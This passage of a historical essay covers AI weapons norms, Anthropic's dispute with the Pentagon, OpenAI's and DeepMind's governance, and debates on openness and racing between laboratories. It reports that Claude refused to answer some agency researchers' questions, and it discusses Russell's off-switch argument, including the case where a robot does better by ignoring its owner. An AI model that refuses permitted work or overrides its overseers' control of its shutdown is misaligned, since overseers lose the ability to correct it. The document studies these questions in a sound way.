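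In April 2018 some of them threatened a boycott. The Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST), a leading university, had a research centre that appeared to be working on autonomous weapons with Hanwha Systems, a large arms company. Belfield reports that fifty people committed to boycott all collaboration with any part of KAIST, and that the university soon clarified that it would not work on such weapons. This is what one would expect if the norm had some force. But KAIST may never have planned to build the weapons, so the case does not show how strong the norm was.

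In March 2018 the public learned that Google was working on Project Maven, a Defense Department project that used machine learning to identify objects in drone footage. In April about 3,000 employees signed a letter opposing Google's involvement. In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract and published a set of AI principles, which included a promise not to build weapons. In October it withdrew from the bidding for a large military cloud-computing contract.

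Maven was not an autonomous weapon by the letter's definition, because the software labelled images for human analysts. The employees objected to work that the signatories of 2015 had not opposed, so either the norm had widened or the employees were also acting on a broader dislike of military work. Belfield, who attributes such successes largely to the scarcity of AI talent, wrote in 2020 that activism had "temporarily paused" relations between the American military and technology companies.

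### Google drops its pledge and Anthropic keeps two limits

In February 2025 Google removed the promise about weapons from its principles. Hassabis, who had signed the letter ten years earlier, explained the revision in a post with James Manyika, a senior Google executive. They cited a global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead. The change did not commit Google to building autonomous weapons, and a person can consistently want governments to ban a weapon while declining to promise unilateral restraint. But the signatories had expected the same fear of falling behind rivals to drive an arms race.

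That July four American AI companies signed contracts of up to $200 million each with the Defense Department, according to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. One was Anthropic. The department and security agencies have reportedly used its Claude models for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. In negotiations Anthropic asked for two exceptions to the military's use of Claude: fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon held that private companies should not constrain military action. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a "supply-chain risk", a label meant for suppliers who expose military systems to sabotage.

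Anthropic refuses for a different reason than the one in the letter. The company holds that today's models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and would endanger both American troops and civilians. Better models would remove that objection, but someone worried about an arms race would consider more reliable weapons more dangerous, because more armies will want them.

The courts have split. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California found one designation "illegal and baseless" (The Daily Record, *Federal judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklisting*, 2026). In an earlier ruling, she had observed that the Pentagon "could just stop using Claude" (The Week, *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*). The government maintained that it had acted because Anthropic rejected its contract terms, not because of the company's opinions.

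On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a second designation, made under a different law. The majority wrote that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in the Associated Press's *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026)). Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency. The Pentagon feared that a refusal during an operation could lead to deaths.

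Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (Varona, 2026) reports the company's argument that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. The request was still pending on 10 November, when *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026) described a brief against it.

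In 2018 researchers had threatened a university that seemed willing to build weapons, but in 2026 a government penalised Anthropic, which had set limits on them. Executives have said the dispute could cost the company billions of dollars. By May the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from Google, xAI and six other companies on its classified systems. One supplier's refusal therefore does little to keep AI out of weapons while others will sell without the same conditions. Despite the penalty, Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*.

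### The UN talks

The ban was up to governments. In late 2013 they had agreed to discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. The subject was therefore on the UN's agenda before the researchers wrote their letter. The convention has 128 member states and decides by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

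Its review conference of November 2026 was the best chance so far. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had supported a call to negotiate an instrument. In *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Human Rights Watch urged the conference to allow one year to negotiate a binding protocol. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*.

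After a night of argument over a few words, the conference ended early on Saturday 21 November. The delegates gave a group of government experts two years to "elaborate" an instrument and left open whether it will be binding. The UN's disarmament chief called this a "significant achievement", but Tegmark complained that states had agreed to "just talk about the issue, for the 14th year".

Some observers and former officers now suggest negotiating outside the convention, so that no single country can veto a treaty. Governments did this with anti-personnel mines in the 1990s, but the United States, Russia and China have never joined the resulting treaty.

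## Public benefit as an organisation's promise: DeepMind, OpenAI and the new institutes

Hassabis and his co-founders tried to limit military use of their work when they sold DeepMind to Google in January 2014, more than a year before he signed the weapons letter. They asked for conditions that included an ethics board. In December 2015, OpenAI's founders instead set up their laboratory as a non-profit, which nobody could own.

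Both were institutional commitments, meaning attempts to make an organisation keep a promise even after the people who made it have left, changed their minds or gained a strong financial reason to break it. Such commitments vary in how binding they are.

A statement of purpose is the least binding promise an organisation can make. Google printed its motto, "Don't Be Evil", in the prospectus for its 2004 share sale, but Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* points out that it had no legal force. Managers who ignore such a statement risk embarrassment and angry staff.

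A governance body has power if it can stop the managers from doing something. Its strength depends on who can dismiss its members, how much they know about the organisation's work, and whether the managers can stop calling meetings.

A legal duty lets somebody enforce the promise in court. In an interview with Boston 25 News, the law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Musk's purchase of Twitter. Musk offered so much that refusing would have breached the directors' duty to shareholders, even if they had thought him the wrong owner. A public benefit corporation pledges to balance its shareholders' interests with a public purpose, so its directors can consider more than the price. But they can still choose the more profitable option, and public benefit is much harder to measure than profit.

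### DeepMind's ethics board

Neither Google nor DeepMind has published the terms of the sale, the names of the board's members or any minutes. The available accounts come from journalists and biographers who interviewed participants, often years later. By these accounts, Google agreed to keep DeepMind's technology out of military use and to let a board that included outsiders oversee any system approaching human-level intelligence.

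The board seems to have met once, in the summer of 2015, at the headquarters of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. Musk, an early investor in DeepMind, came away thinking the board was worthless, his chief of staff at the time later said. By December, Musk and another attendee, LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, were funding OpenAI. Google therefore had a good reason not to invite them back, whatever it thought of the board.

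Google never announced that the board had ended. In 2017 DeepMind opened a research unit on ethics and society, which could publish studies but not veto anything. DeepMind's founders spent several years negotiating for a legal structure that would give the company more independence, until Google ended the talks in 2021. Two years later Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain.

DeepMind thus had a governance board with formal power, but the promise bound Google little more than a statement of purpose would have, because Google could let the board lapse without telling anyone. A public list of members would have helped, since reporters could have asked them when they last met. The episode is better evidence of the founders' attitudes, since they cared enough about the misuse of AI to raise it while negotiating the sale of their company, a year before the Puerto Rico conference.

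### What OpenAI's founders put in writing

OpenAI incorporated in Delaware on 8 December 2015, three days before its public launch. The certificate of incorporation, attached to OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017) for California's charity regulator, set up a non-profit "exclusively for charitable and/or educational purposes". OpenAI would fund the research, development and distribution of AI technology, and "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". It had no shares. The certificate permanently dedicated its property to these purposes, and if OpenAI closed, any remaining assets would go to another charity or to a government.

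From its first day, OpenAI had a legal duty of a kind that DeepMind never had, but the duty was loose. The certificate's statement of purpose did not require OpenAI to make AI safe, and the words "when applicable" let the founders decide what to release. The board could do little to check them either. Under the bylaws, the board elected its own members, and directors could remove one another without giving a reason. When OpenAI filed the form in August 2017, the three directors were Musk, Altman and Christopher Clark.

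The public announcement came on 11 December, during the week of the NIPS conference. OpenAI (2015) gave its goal as advancing digital intelligence in the way most likely to benefit humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It said that a non-profit could build value for everyone instead of for shareholders, and that when human-level AI came within reach, it would be important to have a leading laboratory that could put a good outcome for all ahead of its own interests. Musk and Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, were co-chairs. Sutskever directed the research, Greg Brockman was chief technology officer, and Bengio was an adviser.

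The text on OpenAI's page no longer includes the word "safely". It now states that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), which reproduced the press release for FLI on the day of the launch, has "as is possible safely". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quotes the same wording from OpenAI's website. The founders evidently put a safety limit on distribution, and somebody later removed it, perhaps only to tidy an awkward phrase.

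The word had probably disappeared by the middle of 2025. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) counted words in 424 articles collected from OpenAI's website up to July of that year. It found no uses of "safe", "safely" or "safety" in 2015 and a combined 687 in 2024. Only 16 of the 424 articles contained "ethics" or a related word. These are raw counts, so much of the increase may come from OpenAI publishing more. They show how OpenAI described its work, which is a poor guide to how carefully it did the work.

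### The billion dollars

The founders announced that their backers had committed $1 billion, of which they expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" in the next few years. Besides Musk and Altman, the backers included Hoffman, the investor Peter Thiel, Amazon's cloud-computing business and the Indian company Infosys.

Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million. Musk wrote in an email that they needed a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless", suggested announcing $1 billion, and promised to cover whatever others did not give. Citizen Digital's *OpenAI publishes Elon Musk’s emails. ‘We’re sad that it’s come to this’* dates the email to 22 November 2015, less than three weeks before the launch. The non-profit received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, according to OpenAI (2024). The figure given for Musk's donations at the 2026 trial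 was $38 million.

Donors gave about $135 million in total, roughly a seventh of the announced sum. This was still more than Altman and Brockman had originally hoped for, so the shortfall did not by itself sink their plan. The email shows that the figure was meant partly to impress. OpenAI was trying to hire researchers whom Google could pay very well, and a candidate in December 2015 had no way to find out that most of the billion was one man's promise to cover what other donors did not give.

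### Why start another laboratory?

Altman gave one reason in an email to Musk on 25 May 2015. He wrote that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first", according to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

Musk's explanation is more personal. He testified in 2026 that he had asked Larry Page, Google's co-founder, what would happen if AI wiped out all humans. He said Page replied that this would be fine as long as the AI survived, and called him a "speciesist" for caring more about people than about machines. The Indian Express quotes Musk telling the court that this insult was the reason OpenAI exists. He also said that Page never spoke to him again after Musk recruited Sutskever from Google.

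This is Musk's memory of a private argument, which he recounted in court while suing a competitor. Tegmark partly supports his account. He heard the two men argue at a party and reported the word "speciesist" in *Life 3.0* in 2017, before any of the founders had sued another. In Tegmark's version, however, Page thought that digital life was the natural next step in evolution and that things would almost certainly turn out well if people did not try to stop or enslave it. That is much more hopeful than the opinion Musk attributes to him. Page may have expressed both opinions, but Musk is the only source for the more shocking one.

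The case for a non-profit rival to Google was roughly that nobody could stop the development of AI, and that whoever first built a machine as capable as people would gain enormous power. In 2015 Google looked likely to be first, since it had, as Musk put it, "all the money, all the computers and all the talent". Google answered to shareholders and, if Musk was right, to a founder who was not worried about human extinction. On this argument, a second strong laboratory with no shareholders would prevent one company from gaining that power alone.

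Others objected that a new laboratory would turn Google's lead into a race. Suppose, for illustration, that Google is two years ahead of its rivals. It can spend nearly two years testing a dangerous system and still release it first. If a rival closes the gap to three months, Google can test for less than three months before it risks being overtaken, and the rival is under the same pressure. Stuart Russell, whom Musk's lawyers hired as an expert witness at $5,000 an hour, made a related point at the trial. According to AP, he said that the first company to reach human-level AI would have a very big advantage, and that the winner-take-all struggle was itself a threat to humanity.

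The objection holds only if Google would have used its two-year lead for testing. If Page did not care about the danger, a long lead would not have improved safety, and a rival would have done little harm. The argument for OpenAI therefore depends a good deal on Page's attitude, and there is little evidence of what that was. It also depends on OpenAI staying independent and unselfish. Unless at least one of the two laboratories shares what it builds, control is only divided between two small groups of people.

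The founders were thinking like competitors within a year. In a 2016 email to a colleague at another of his companies, Musk worried that OpenAI was "not moving fast enough to catch up" with DeepMind and that the non-profit form might have been a mistake. *Elon Musk’s courtroom showdown with Sam Altman started this week*, by Delouya, Gold and Maruf, describes the email, which jurors saw. The email is good evidence for the objection because Musk wrote it privately, long before the lawsuit. But it does not show that OpenAI caused the race, since Facebook and Baidu were already spending heavily on AI when OpenAI began.

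### How the non-profit acquired a company

By early 2017, OpenAI's leaders had concluded that human-level AI would require computing power costing billions of dollars a year, more than they thought donors would give. That autumn, they and Musk discussed adding a for-profit company. Musk wanted to hold a majority of the shares, control the board at first, and be chief executive. The others refused. In February 2018, Musk forwarded an email suggesting that OpenAI attach itself to Tesla "as its cash cow", called it exactly right, and soon left OpenAI.

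OpenAI published this account in 2024, while it was fighting Musk's claims, but the emails it quotes support the part about Tesla. Musk told the court that he left to concentrate on his other companies.

In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit partnership under the non-profit's control and capped investors' returns. OpenAI warned investors in the partnership agreement that the non-profit had no duty to make profits for them, and that it would be wise to think of an investment as something like a donation, according to its *Form 990*, a tax return. Microsoft still invested, and its investment eventually became very large.

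In November 2023 the non-profit's board used its power to dismiss Altman as chief executive. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave, many of them for jobs that Microsoft had offered. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board. The directors had the legal right to dismiss him, but in practice they could do so only if the employees and Microsoft accepted it, because a company that depends on scarce staff and one very large investor can become worthless in a week if both leave.

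### Musk's lawsuit as evidence about 2015

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in 2024, claiming that they had broken a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves, and that Microsoft had helped them. A charitable trust arises when somebody gives money on the understanding that the recipient will hold it for a particular charitable purpose. Musk therefore had to prove what the founders had agreed when he gave his money and what OpenAI later did with it.

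In an earlier order, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's restructuring because the existence of a trust was "a toss-up", as Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reports. In January 2026 she sent the case to trial, saying there was "plenty of evidence" that OpenAI's leaders had given assurances about keeping the non-profit structure, according to Reuters' *Musk lawsuit over OpenAI for-profit conversion can head to trial* (2026). She was deciding only whether a jury should hear the claim, which requires much less evidence than proving it.

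At the trial, which began in Oakland in late April, Musk testified that he could have founded OpenAI as a business but chose a charity. The documents from 2015 partly support him. *The Indian Express* noted that the word "charity" does not appear in the launch announcement, but the certificate from three days earlier commits OpenAI to charitable purposes and rules out private gain.

On 20 November 2015 Musk wrote to Altman that it was "probably better to have a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit", a C corp being an ordinary American company. He may have changed his mind in the three weeks before OpenAI was announced, but the email makes it hard to believe that he always regarded a pure non-profit as essential. In 2017, according to OpenAI's lawyer, Musk had his advisers register a for-profit corporation in OpenAI's name. Musk told the court he could accept a for-profit subsidiary as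 long as it did not "overtake" the non-profit. He also admitted that he had not read the fine print of a four-page plan to raise $10 billion that Altman sent him in 2018.

Musk also claimed to have come up with the idea and the name, recruited the key people and provided all the initial money. Altman's email of May 2015 shows that Altman was considering a rival to Google early on, though the two men may have discussed it before then. On 22 November, Brockman wrote to Musk that he, Altman and Sutskever were looking for a new name and would welcome ideas, which is consistent with Musk's claim to have chosen the name but does not prove it.

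Brockman, a defendant, testified that the mission had always been his main goal and that it was Musk who wanted sole control. He remembered Musk insisting that people needed to know Musk was in charge. Each side accused the other of trying to seize the laboratory, and billions of dollars depended on which side was believed. The emails are better evidence than either man's memory because the writers did not know how the quarrel would turn out. But the litigants chose which emails to publish or show jurors, and OpenAI's 2024 post quotes only parts of several.

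On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. The judge did not have to follow the advisory jury, but she accepted its finding at once and dismissed the case. She said that a substantial amount of evidence supported the finding (Michigan Public, 2026). The time limit was three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment (The Free Press Journal, *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits*). Musk's three claims could therefore cover only harm suffered after August 2021, August 2022 and November 2021 (International Business Times, *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*). He had argued that he did not grasp the full extent of the change until 2023.

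The verdict therefore does not settle what the founders promised in 2015. OpenAI's lawyer said it showed that the lawsuit was an attempt to sabotage a competitor, while Musk said that Altman and Brockman had plainly stolen a charity and the only question was when. The jury found neither. Musk said he would appeal.

The case also exposed a weakness in OpenAI's original legal duty to benefit the public. Members of the public generally cannot sue a charity for neglecting its purpose, though state attorneys general can and donors sometimes can. The donor who sued in this case was a competitor and had waited years to do so.

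### OpenAI's structure now

Musk had also asked the court to undo a restructuring that OpenAI completed on 28 October 2025. OpenAI had earlier planned to end the non-profit's control of the company, but after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, it announced that the non-profit would stay in control.

According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the non-profit is now the OpenAI Foundation, and the business is OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation. At the restructuring, the Foundation held 26% of the Group's shares, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors 47%. The Foundation alone appoints the Group's directors and can replace them at any time.

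The attorneys general demanded conditions before agreeing not to object. An ordinary public benefit corporation must balance profit against its purpose, but the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires the Group's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, in matters of safety and security. A safety committee of the Foundation can halt the release of a model even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The Foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or mission, and he can hire experts at its expense to examine the plan. A court in San Francisco settles disputes.

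This duty is much more precise than the one in the 2015 certificate, and a public official now monitors compliance. OpenAI is therefore further along the scale than DeepMind ever was. But most of the Foundation's directors are also directors of the Group. When the restructuring closed, only Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sat on the Foundation's board but not the Group's, and a second such director was due within a year. The Foundation's board can also give up its controlling shares. In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), Not For Private Gain, a coalition of critics, judged the result "inherently contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission" but a substantial improvement on the original plan.

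The Foundation's stake in OpenAI and its rights to further shares were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, more than the assets of any other American charity, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The Foundation had begun that year with about $14 million on hand, and it gave away about $41 million. That was a tiny share of its new wealth, but it had owned the shares for only two months and could not simply spend them. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought the non-profit should have received more than half of the company.

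A larger stake would have worsened another problem, the Foundation's dependence on OpenAI's share price. In 2015 the founders wanted a laboratory free of any need for financial return, but the Foundation's ability to fund disease research or anything else now depends mainly on that price. At the end of 2025, a 10% fall would have cost the Foundation about $14 billion, and it receives significant extra shares if the price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. If the safety committee halts an important release, it may well reduce its own charity's funds. The directors are not allowed to consider investors' losses, but they will know about them.

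Public shareholders would add to the pressure. OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock-market listing in June 2026 without settling on a date, according to *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026). The company later postponed its plans, and Brockman has said he thinks it will be ready in 2027.

### Three university centres

Between 2014 and 2016, universities including Cambridge also founded centres to study the effects of AI. None of these centres builds commercial systems, so committing to public benefit is much easier for them than for a company, which might have to give up a profitable product.

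| Centre | Money | Early leaders | Remit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, Stanford (2014) | Gift from Eric Horvitz and his wife Mary, amount unpublished | Horvitz; Barbara Grosz; Russ Altman | A study of AI's effects on society every five years for a century |
| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, Cambridge (announced 2015, opened 2016) | £10 million from the Leverhulme Trust | Huw Price; Stephen Cave | Opportunities and risks of AI, across the sciences and humanities |
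| Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley (2016) | About $5.5 million from Open Philanthropy, with smaller grants from others | Stuart Russell | Technical research on making AI systems beneficial |

Although its subject is the vaguest, the Stanford study has the firmest timetable. Its first panel, chaired by the computer scientist Peter Stone, reported in September 2016 on how AI might affect a typical North American city by 2030. The panel covered transport, health care, schools and policing and, much like Horvitz's 2009 panel, saw no imminent threat to humankind. More panels will follow, so the study does not depend on this one being right.

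Cambridge announced the Leverhulme Centre on 3 December 2015, eight days before OpenAI's launch. Its £10 million in funding was about 1.5% of the $1 billion OpenAI advertised, but about a ninth of what OpenAI's donors actually gave. Price brought in philosophers, social scientists and computer scientists, with partners that included Imperial College London and Russell's group at Berkeley. They have studied questions including whether people can see how an algorithm reaches its decisions and how AI may affect democracy. In 2019 they ran a competition in which AI programs took tests designed for animals.

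The Berkeley centre is the most closely tied to long-term risk. Russell wanted to replace machines that pursue a fixed objective with machines that are uncertain what people want and try to find out. One of his group's early results concerned the off switch. Suppose a robot estimates that an action is equally likely to be worth +3 or −2 to its owner. Acting at once has an expected value of ½ × 3 + ½ × (−2) = 0.5, and switching itself off has a value of 0. If the robot lets its owner decide, and she allows the action only when it is good for her, the expected value is ½ × 3 + ½ × 0 = 1.5, so the robot does best by leaving her in control of the switch. A robot that was certain of its objective would gain nothing by asking, and one whose owner often makes mistakes might do better to ignore her.

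All three centres have a stated purpose, a host university with legal duties, and funders who can decline to renew a grant. They can study and criticise AI and train people to make it safer, but they have no say over what DeepMind or OpenAI releases. Even if Russell's group published a proof that a robot should accept its off switch, a company would still decide whether to build a robot that does.

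## Openness and cooperation between rivals

In 2015 and 2016, people who worried that competition could undermine safety often recommended both that AI laboratories be open about their work and that they cooperate with one another. For example, a company might need six extra months to make its robot reliably accept being switched off. If a rival sold a less carefully built robot in the meantime, the company might lose its customers, and the public would get the less safe robot anyway.

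A laboratory can be open by publishing its results, code, data or trained models, describing its safety methods, or telling outsiders what its systems can do and what it plans next. Rivals cooperate when they give up something for each other, such as a lead of several months, a trade secret or a profitable contract. Two laboratories could cooperate in near-total secrecy by agreeing to test their systems for another year. If a competitor then published all its code, their agreement would be harder to keep, because anyone who downloaded the code might overtake the two laboratories while they tested.

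### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a mathematical model to show how competition could make AI developers careless. In the model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works with a probability equal to the winner's level of safety, and otherwise causes a disaster.

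Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, and one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have µ = 1 and *e* = 1, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. If both choose complete safety, each wins half the time and has an expected value of 0.5. If one team lowers its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 59.5%. A tenth of its wins would be disasters, but its expected value still rises to 0.595 × 0.9, or about 0.54. The other team has the same incentive, so they keep undercutting each other until both reach 0.5, where each has an expected value of 0.25. They stop there because a team that cut further, to 0.4, would lower its expected value to about 0.238, and one that went back up to 0.6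 would lower it to 0.243. The chance of disaster is then one in two, and each team's expected value is half what it would be if both had kept complete safety.

With an enmity of 0.5, the same two teams behave differently. If both choose complete safety, each can expect 0.5 × 1 from winning plus 0.5 × 0.5 from losing, for a total of 0.75. A team that cut its safety to 0.9 could expect only about 0.74, so neither does, and there is no disaster.

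When no team knows any team's capability, each of *n* teams chooses a safety level of µ/(*en*), capped at 1, which is complete safety. Here *e* is the enmity between teams, and µ measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. At µ = 1 and full enmity (*e* = 1), the chance of disaster is two-thirds with three teams and 80% with five. With two teams at full enmity, the risk is 95% if µ is 0.1, because the teams are so nearly equal that a small cut in safety decides the race. For the same two teams, the risk is zero if µ is 2.

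The formulas also cover teams that know more. For two teams and µ = 1, they give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity | Neither team knows any capabilities | Each team knows only its own | Each team knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Knowledge of capabilities is dangerous because a team that knows it is weak also knows that it can win only by taking risks. When both teams' capabilities are known, the size of the leader's lead limits how much safety it can choose. At full enmity, a team that is 0.2 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.2, because the second team would benefit from undercutting it on safety if it chose a higher level.

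Armstrong and colleagues summarised this by writing that the danger increases the more the teams know about each other and themselves. Their formulas don't always support this, since at an enmity of 0.5 two teams that know everything are safer than two that know only about themselves. Adding teams usually increases the danger too, but it can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability and µ is high, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that took risks.

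These percentages are not forecasts. The model assumes that the first team to finish takes the whole prize and that precautions always slow a team down. A critic who expects AI to improve gradually can reject the first assumption, since coming second may then still be worth a great deal. The model also leaves out norms, so its formulas don't account for colleagues shunning a team that cuts corners.

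Still, the model shows that cooperation could help if rivals became less hostile or agreed to keep their safety higher than competition alone would allow. Armstrong and colleagues suggested building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects, because "friendly teams make friendly AIs". But a team that shares its discoveries also shows its rivals how capable it is, and in the model that knowledge can raise the risk. Armstrong and colleagues also admitted that keeping capabilities secret makes it harder to build trust.

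### Bostrom on openness

Bostrom (2016) took up the conflict in a longer paper, *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, prompted partly by the launch of OpenAI. He broadly favoured sharing in the near term. Code costs almost nothing to copy, so publishing it lets more people use what already exists. Applications such as safer cars could save many lives, since about 1.2 million people die on the world's roads each year. Openness also helps laboratories recruit, because talented young researchers prefer employers who let them publish and build a reputation.

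Bostrom thought the long-term effects of openness were much less clear. If everyone has the same algorithms, the leading laboratory's advantage shrinks, more competitors stay close behind it, and it has less time for safety work. This was also the objection to founding OpenAI as a rival to Google. Bostrom added that some delay may be unavoidable if engineers can design the controls only once the rest of the system is finished. A leader whose safe system ran a hundred times more slowly than an unsafe one would also be at a disadvantage in a close race.

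Musk had defended openness by arguing that the best protection against misuse was to "empower as many people as possible to have AI", so that no small group could dominate the rest. Bostrom agreed that openness made such domination less likely, but he doubted that many powerful AI systems would keep one another in check for humanity's benefit. He pointed out that the existence of many competing modern humans did little to protect the other hominid species that once lived alongside them. Laboratories that built on the same published code might also copy the same flaw.

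Sharing code would not make the laboratories equal either, because they would still have different amounts of computing power, which would then matter more. This could favour rich companies and governments, which can buy more computers, although a small group might still win if the last missing piece were one clever idea. A promise to share algorithms therefore helps a university group less than it helps a competitor with far more processors.

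Secrecy can also harm safety. A laboratory soon finds out if its system doesn't work, but it may easily deceive itself about whether the system is safe. Outside researchers can correct such mistakes only if they can examine the work. Bostrom therefore treated different kinds of openness separately. He thought sharing safety techniques was "unambiguously good", as long as it didn't reveal too much else, and he generally welcomed openness about goals and governance. Openness about capabilities would help governments and the public prepare, but it might also intensify the race, as in the model he had published with Armstrong and Shulman.

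For code and scientific results, he thought the answer could depend on timing. If very advanced AI is decades away, whatever a laboratory publishes now will have spread by then anyway, so it can publish now and stop later. But a laboratory that keeps the option to stop has not committed to sharing its most valuable results, so its rivals have no reason to feel safer about losing to it, and the public has no guarantee of a share.

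Bostrom also wanted rivals to have a stake in each other's success, for instance by owning each other's shares. If DeepMind owned a fifth of a competitor, it would lose less by coming second to that competitor. In the model's terms, shared ownership lowers enmity without revealing anybody's code.

In the summer of 2016, Krakovna reported in *Clopen AI* that people disagreed about openness both inside and outside the AI safety community. She thought many people's fear of concentrated power was justified.

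### What OpenAI meant by "open"

When OpenAI launched in December 2015, it said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code, and would share any patents with the world. Its founders praised open-source AI in interviews. On 2 January 2016, Hassabis emailed Musk that open-sourcing AI was no panacea and might increase the danger, and linked to a blog post called "Should AI Be Open?" The exchange became an exhibit in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, and Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) reproduces it.

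Musk forwarded the message to Sutskever, who replied the same day that the blog post concerned a "hard takeoff", in which an AI system becomes vastly more capable in a very short time. He argued that if this happened, and if safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous with enormous amounts of hardware to build the unsafe kind. It would therefore make sense "to start being less open" as they got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "open" in OpenAI meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it was built, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk replied "Yup", copying Altman and Brockman.

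In an email written when OpenAI was three weeks old, Sutskever added in brackets that sharing everything was definitely the right strategy for the time being, "for recruitment purposes". OpenAI quoted the email in the main text of a 2024 post to show that Musk had never expected it to give away advanced AI, but ended the quotation just before the bracketed remark.

The exchange supports OpenAI's point about Musk. It also shows that the founders' openness policy in early 2016 was the reversible kind that Bostrom said could not serve as a commitment. They had not broken an explicit promise, because the phrase "strongly encouraged" was not binding and their certificate of incorporation committed them to open-source technology only "when applicable". But a researcher who joined that spring because she believed in open science had no way of knowing that the chief scientist expected the openness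 to end.

Hassabis was not a neutral adviser, since DeepMind was ahead and secrecy tends to benefit whoever is ahead. Bostrom thanks Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman in his paper for comments or discussion, so the arguments against openness had some support from people with a commercial interest in them. Sutskever's reply is more telling, because he accepted the main point within hours even though he was building a laboratory whose name and reputation depended on openness.

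The public learned of the plan in 2018, when OpenAI published its Charter. OpenAI was still publishing most of its research, but it expected to publish less because of safety and security concerns, while sharing safety, policy and standards research became more important. This is close to what Bostrom recommended. When OpenAI released its GPT-4 model in March 2023, it withheld the model's size and training method, citing competition as well as safety. It is hard to tell whether OpenAI became secretive for the reasons it gave in the Charter, because a laboratory would withhold much the same information to slow down careless rivals as to protect its profits.

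### The Partnership on AI

While OpenAI's founders were privately planning to share less, several larger companies publicly promoted cooperation. On 28 September 2016, at IBM's Watson headquarters in New York, researchers from Amazon, Facebook, Google and DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft announced a non-profit called the Partnership on AI (DeepMind, 2016). OpenAI was not a founding member.

Suleyman of DeepMind and Horvitz of Microsoft were the partnership's first co-chairs, according to *The Biggest Companies in AI Partner to Keep AI Safe* (Conn, 2016). The other company representatives included LeCun and Rossi, who by then was at IBM. Suleyman, Horvitz and Rossi had all sat on the scientific committee for the Puerto Rico conference, so people who had met privately to discuss AI safety were now running the partnership on behalf of their employers. eWeek's *Google, Facebook, Other Tech Giants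 Form AI Partnership* traces the idea to conversations among the companies' research scientists over the previous year or so.

The Partnership aimed to study and develop best practices, improve public understanding, and give people a place to discuss AI's effects. Its founders also adopted eight tenets, which McGill University's *Google, Facebook, Amazon, Microsoft and IBM join forces to set guidelines* (2016) describes as a way to achieve responsible development. They promised, among other things, to try to benefit as many people as possible, to protect privacy, and to create a culture of cooperation, trust and openness among AI scientists and engineers.

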